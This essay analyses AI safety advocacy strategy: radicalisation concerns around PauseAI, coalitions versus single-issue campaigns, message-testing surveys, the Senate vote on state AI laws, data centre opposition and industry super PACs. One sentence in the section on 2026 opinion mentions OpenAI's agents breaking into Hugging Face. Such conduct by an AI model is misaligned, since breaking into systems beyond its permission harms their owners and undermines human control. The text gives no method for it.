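Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI doom predictions, told Fortune that young, anxious people looking for a purpose "can be radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric", even if nobody tells them to be violent. She named Eliezer Yudkowsky as someone who keeps insisting that extinction is imminent. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned in the same article against confusing people who want to destroy technology violently with those who want regulation or a pause.

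Lubrano and Weiss-Blatt are partly answering different questions. Lubrano is right that PauseAI's aims and methods are peaceful, but a peaceful group could still frighten someone into violence. Weiss-Blatt's argument is plausible because a person who thinks everyone will soon die may feel that ordinary rules no longer matter. Brennan's account of how high-demand groups go wrong begins with a similar belief.

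But her argument is about the warning, which would remain if PauseAI closed. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all signed a statement that AI could cause extinction. A frightened young man could read it alone and find nobody to talk to about it. A group can at least offer him something legal to do and people who might notice if he became dangerous. The Zizians had no public campaign to join and still became violent.

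Campaigners can still choose what they say alongside the warning. Telling people that extinction is certain leaves them with nothing to lose. If they hear instead that the danger is serious but a treaty could prevent it, they have a reason to write to a politician. Yudkowsky does call for a treaty, but a reader who is already desperate may remember only the warning that everyone will die.

One case can't settle whether joining a campaign makes people more likely to turn violent. Suppose 50,000 people are badly frightened of AI and 10,000 of them have joined a campaign's forum. If joining has no effect on violence, an attacker from this group has a 20% chance of being a member. If joining doubles the risk, the chance is 33%. An attacker's membership is therefore only weak evidence that joining made him more dangerous. Moreno-Gama also posted just 34 messages in two years, about one every three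 weeks, which doesn't suggest that the forum dominated his life.

The forum didn't prevent the attack either, if he did what prosecutors say. Moderators of a public chat server see only what people choose to write there, and an ambiguous message gives them little to report to the police. Banning everyone who sounds extreme would protect PauseAI's reputation, but those people would then talk elsewhere, possibly only to others who had been banned. A moderator who stays in touch with such a person is more likely to hear about a plan, but if the person attacks someone anyway, PauseAI will have to explain why it let him stay.

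## Single-issue campaigns and broad coalitions

PauseAI and ControlAI campaign mainly on catastrophic risk. Most people who worry about AI are worried about other things, such as their jobs, their children, surveillance or a data centre planned near their home. A safety group can look for the minority who share its main fear, or it can work with people who don't.

### The trade between size and control

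A broad coalition is harder for a politician to ignore but easier for her to split. Suppose a representative won her district by 5,000 votes. If 1,000 of her voters switch to her opponent over extinction risk, her lead shrinks by 2,000 and she keeps her seat. If another 9,000 switch over AI's effects on children and jobs, she loses. But she can win back 5,000 of those 9,000 by promising age limits for chatbots, and the other 4,000 by promising money for retraining. She then loses only the original 1,000 and keeps her seat without doing anything to slow AI.

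Safety groups need coalition partners who will refuse to make separate deals, and those partners will want help with their own demands in return. But many of the laws that would satisfy these partners would have little effect on the race to AGI.

| Worry | A law that might satisfy people | Likely effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Money for retraining | Very little |
| Children | Age limits on chatbots | Very little |
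| Surveillance | Limits on how police and employers use AI | Little |
| Data centres | A local ban on building them | Some delay, unless the company builds elsewhere |
| Extinction | A pause in training more capable models | Large, if rivals have to pause too |

Some laws could serve several groups at once. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that anger over teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. These rules would also cover more dangerous systems. They compare this with the way separate worries about dirty air, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. They admit that a campaign could win age limits and nothing more. Testing before release also would not stop a company from training new models.

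### Which messages people prefer

Trippenbach and his co-authors work for a think tank (the Centre for Future Generations), a campaign agency (Blue State), and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to make the public care about AI. In October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which worries would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the strongest and the weakest in each set.

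Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also scored well, and more consistently. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, while people more often picked inequality, mental health and extinction as the weakest. Extinction had the lowest score overall, though it ranked fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health theme's score. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of one can matter a lot.

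This method ranks messages but doesn't measure how many people each one would move. If four messages would get 10%, 9%, 8% and 7% of people to act, the last could lose every comparison and still be nearly as useful as the others. A message that most people dislike can also have many supporters in a large country, since one American adult in a thousand is about 270,000 people. ControlAI's *Sign our open statement*, which opens with a warning about human extinction, has more than 200,000 signatures.

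Social Change Lab ran a stronger test in Britain in March 2026, randomly assigning 3,467 adults to read about different harms. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores are positions on a scale, not percentages of people. The British and American results agree on extinction but not on jobs, perhaps because the American test had no environmental theme to compete with jobs.

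Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction does badly because people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to things outside their own experience. They took these explanations from research on other subjects and haven't tested them on AI.

People who choose to hear the case for AI existential risk can become more worried about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who filled in surveys before and after a discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would kill or severely disempower humanity rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. But most people wouldn't attend such a talk, and attendees gave their second estimate straight afterwards,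 so the surveys don't show whether the change lasted.

A coalition may not have to choose between AI's immediate harms and the risk of extinction. In a University of Zurich study, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran experiments with about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Most people were more concerned about the immediate harms, Neuroscience News reported. Reading about existential risk made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms.

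### From an answer to an action

Saying that a message would make you act is easy. Suppose a message about jobs persuades 30% of people to say they will write to a politician, and 5% of those do. That is 15 letters for every 1,000 people. If a message about extinction persuades only 10% to say they will write, but 25% of those do, it produces 25 letters for every 1,000 people.

Some evidence suggests that jobs would lose support in this way. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely thought of politics as the answer, and often felt it was up to them to retrain. By contrast, concern about extinction has led a few people to fast for weeks or give up shares in Anthropic. The American test gave every answer the same weight, so it couldn't measure that kind of commitment.

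The one action Social Change Lab observed was signing a real petition for AI regulation. More than a quarter of its participants signed, though signing a petition already on the screen takes very little effort.

Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, based on a survey of 2,911 British adults and five focus groups, found that some hopeful messages did well at first but "collapsed on reflection". These messages promised a good future without saying who would deliver it, and opinion about them then split along party lines.

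Campaigns could directly test which messages lead people to act. A group could randomly assign new subscribers different first emails and count how many who received each one come to a meeting in the next six months. Even recruiting people from outside the group for a test is affordable. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal, budgeted about $13,000 to recruit 1,600 people.

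### Did fear of losing control fall?

Advocates of broader messages have cited the Seismic Foundation for the claim that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, but Seismic's press release and later paper don't support it. The foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. One survey can't show a two-year fall unless someone compares it with an earlier survey with the same question.

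In its 2025 press release, *On the Razor's Edge*, the Seismic Foundation reported that 60% of respondents worried about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment. The only 67% figure in the release is the share of parents who would worry if their child had a romantic relationship with an AI. In November, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that concern about losing control was "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls. Readers cannot rely on the fall from 67% to 36% without first seeing both questions.

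A change in how pollsters count answers could by itself produce a fall of that size. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85% of Americans were concerned about this in the summer of 2025, including those who were only "somewhat" concerned. 58% were very or extremely concerned, and 31% were extremely concerned. An older review by AI Impacts similarly found that answers about extinction depend heavily on how the pollster frames the question.

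Opinion of AI became more negative in 2026. Gallup found that 47% of Americans under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* found that 42% of adults in Britain said they deliberately limited their use of AI. But its interviews took place in June, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The main evidence from after the summer is the midterm exit poll, but it combined AI and data centres in one answer, so it can't show whether the incidents made people more afraid of losing control of AI. No pollster appears to have asked the same question about this fear shortly before and after the attack.

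### Leicht's case against a movement

In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht argued that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good. He thinks movements hold together around specific demands, so members often see a new demand as a betrayal. But AI safety policy has to keep changing because the technology does. His example is a limit on training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, which he thought had already become unworkable.

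Campaigners for road safety could move from seat belts to speed limits and keep their supporters, because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. AI safety campaigners have no comparable way to show that the risk of extinction is falling, so Leicht expects their movement to drift towards whatever its members already care about, such as the environment or hostility to big companies. He thinks this is especially likely before the 2028 presidential election, which he expects to be fairly populist.

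Amodei, who runs an AI company that stricter laws would bind, discusses partisanship in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He blames sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024 for a backlash that left AI risk culturally polarised and politically gridlocked.

Leicht also worries about damage to two things the field already has, genuine public support and the standing of experts. A politician listens to 5,000 angry voters mainly because they may speak for many more. If she learns that a few donors paid to recruit them, she may ignore them, and then ignore people who became worried on their own. As for experts, 55% of respondents in Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025) trusted independent experts to make sure AI is developed with proper guardrails, compared with 42% for federal agencies. Leicht fears that the public, which can't tell one safety organisation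 from another, would blame researchers for protesters' mistakes.

Leicht would prefer separate groups that each speak honestly for one constituency, such as artists or workers. His model is Encode, which combined its youth campaigning with work on laws against sexual images of children. These groups could still form alliances over a particular bill, so he opposes a single AI safety movement, not all coalitions.

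### The replies from Humans First and PauseAI

Alex McCoy heads the left coalition at Humans First, a political advocacy group. He told Transformer that Congress will pass laws on AI with or without safety groups, and that whichever groups have organised will shape them. If the safety community stays away, he said, "its concerns will be left out". He doesn't think arguments alone can match the industry's money, so he thinks safety groups need allies with power of their own.

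McCoy thinks lost jobs, surveillance and harm to children have the same cause, which is that a few executives and investors can do what they like. This gives the members of a coalition something in common. But a company could become more accountable, pay its taxes and protect children, and still build superintelligence. For a safety group, the shared view is useful only if it leads to a limit on what companies may build.

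John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, also worries most about extinction but told Transformer that campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination". His career lends some support to Leicht's argument. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to run its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the race was to burn down AI laboratories. He said he regretted the language.

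PauseAI's name is its main protection against capture by other causes. Someone who joins to win licences for musicians can see from the banner that the group has a different goal. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes the group's purpose as turning "loose public concern into a focused political force", and PauseAI has kept that focus while marching with Pull the Plug.

The name PauseAI also partly answers Leicht's point about changing demands, since people can keep wanting a pause whatever happens to chips or training methods. But a treaty has to define which training must stop, and a definition that works one year may miss dangerous systems the next. PauseAI would then have to explain why its demands had changed to members who joined for a simple slogan. The name also puts off people who want AI regulated but not paused.

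Some possible partners distrust safety groups. Chen, in *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, urges people who care about AI's present harms to resist the "AI safety" label, because he fears it will produce a technical bureaucracy that leaves companies' demand for data unchallenged. *We are fighting a shared battle* replies, in effect, that both groups face the same powerful companies and need each other to oppose them.

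### The Senate vote on state AI laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium.

The opponents had little else in common. They included Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator who wanted to protect children and musicians. *AI anxiety surges among Americans in 2025* mentions 260 lawmakers who appealed to Congress in June. Leicht says PauseAI's contribution "paled dramatically" beside the campaign Bannon led.

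The vote also makes opposition look broader than it was. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once he saw it would lose.

Safety groups gained a lot from this fight and gave up almost nothing. California, New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws that the moratorium could have blocked. The coalition only had to agree on what it opposed, so PauseAI could side with Bannon without accepting his politics or getting him to accept a pause. Agreeing on a new law would have been much harder because each partner would have had to decide which demands to leave out.

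Leicht thinks that the opposition worked because senators believed it was genuine, and that visible recruiting by safety groups would have weakened it. Supporters of a federal ban tried again later in 2025 through the annual defence bill. Safety campaigns were better known by then, but the attempt still failed. This is some evidence against Leicht's concern, but only if senators had noticed the campaigns. In December, Trump then signed an order setting up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

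### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

More than 40 organisations have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI and Seismic also endorsed it.

Its sponsors describe it as a declaration for "keeping humans in charge" of AI. An actor can take this to mean that studios shouldn't replace her with a digital copy, and a PauseAI member can take it to mean that nobody should build superintelligence. Safety groups gained respectable allies on both the left and the right, which makes it harder to dismiss them as a few frightened programmers. In return, they shared a slogan that doesn't mention extinction, a small concession because they kept their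 own names and campaigns.

The gain may also be small. The teachers' union has about 1.8 million members, but its leaders can endorse a declaration without asking members to do anything. PauseAI would have a real ally if the union lobbied for a limit on frontier training even when Congress offered it something else, such as money for schools. Recording which endorsers later support a bill to set such a limit would show how many agree with the safety groups on more than the wording of a declaration.

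### Data centres

Local campaigns against data centres have grown much faster than AI safety protests. In 2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were organising against data centres, over twice as many as at the start of the year. In a Gallup poll that May, seven in ten Americans opposed having one nearby. One petition in a small Pennsylvania town gathered 1,800 signatures and ended a data centre project, while the largest march by PauseAI and Pull the Plug that February had about 300 people at its peak.

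Most of these residents worry about electricity bills, water, noise and the landscape. Safety groups didn't start the residents' campaigns and have little say over their demands. Residents have usually won when the company leaves, but it can still build in the next county or another country.

Local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned data centre construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Much of that money would have paid for ordinary computing rather than frontier training, and delayed projects may still go ahead. If a company planned five equal data centres for training, lost one and took six months to replace it, it would have four fifths of its planned computing power for those six months, and it could give its most important model priority.

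Safety groups may have gained more from the politicians involved. Bernie Sanders, a leading voice in the popular backlash against AI, met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February 2026. He also endorsed Daisy Maldonado, an opponent of a $165 billion data centre in New Mexico, who won her primary for local office in June. By September he had introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development. His interest gives the safety groups a national ally with a large following, but it associates a pause more closely with the left, and any law would need Republican votes.

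Joining the residents also has a drawback for experts. Some people in AI safety have publicly corrected what they consider exaggerated claims about data centres. If they keep doing so, they annoy their allies, but stopping would risk the credibility Leicht wants them to protect.

### Leading the Future

The AI industry has its own coalition, Leading the Future, a network of super PACs backed by venture capitalists and AI executives. Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Transformer reported that by April 2026 the network had declared more than $75 million in donations and claimed to have raised $140 million.

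If Leading the Future spread $140 million evenly over all 435 House races, each would get about $320,000, which few voters would notice. It could instead spend $10 million on each of 14 races. Other lawmakers would see what happened to those candidates and might avoid the subject.

The two sides also dispute who is genuine. Marc Andreessen, a prominent technology investor, has dismissed warnings about AI as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money". Leicht predicted this accusation, which is easy for a teachers' union or a residents' association to answer but hard for a safety group that relies on a few rich donors. It fits Leading the Future at least as well, since that group's money comes from people with a financial interest in fewer rules.

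Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a rival group that supports AI safeguards. The gift helps balance the spending, but it makes the group dependent on a frontier company. A campaign for a pause might find it harder to accept Anthropic's money.

Leading the Future supports friendly candidates in both parties, so Democrats' victories in November don't settle whether it failed. A fair test would compare the candidates it opposed with similar candidates it left alone. Even that comparison would miss lawmakers who quietly dropped safety bills for fear of becoming the next target.
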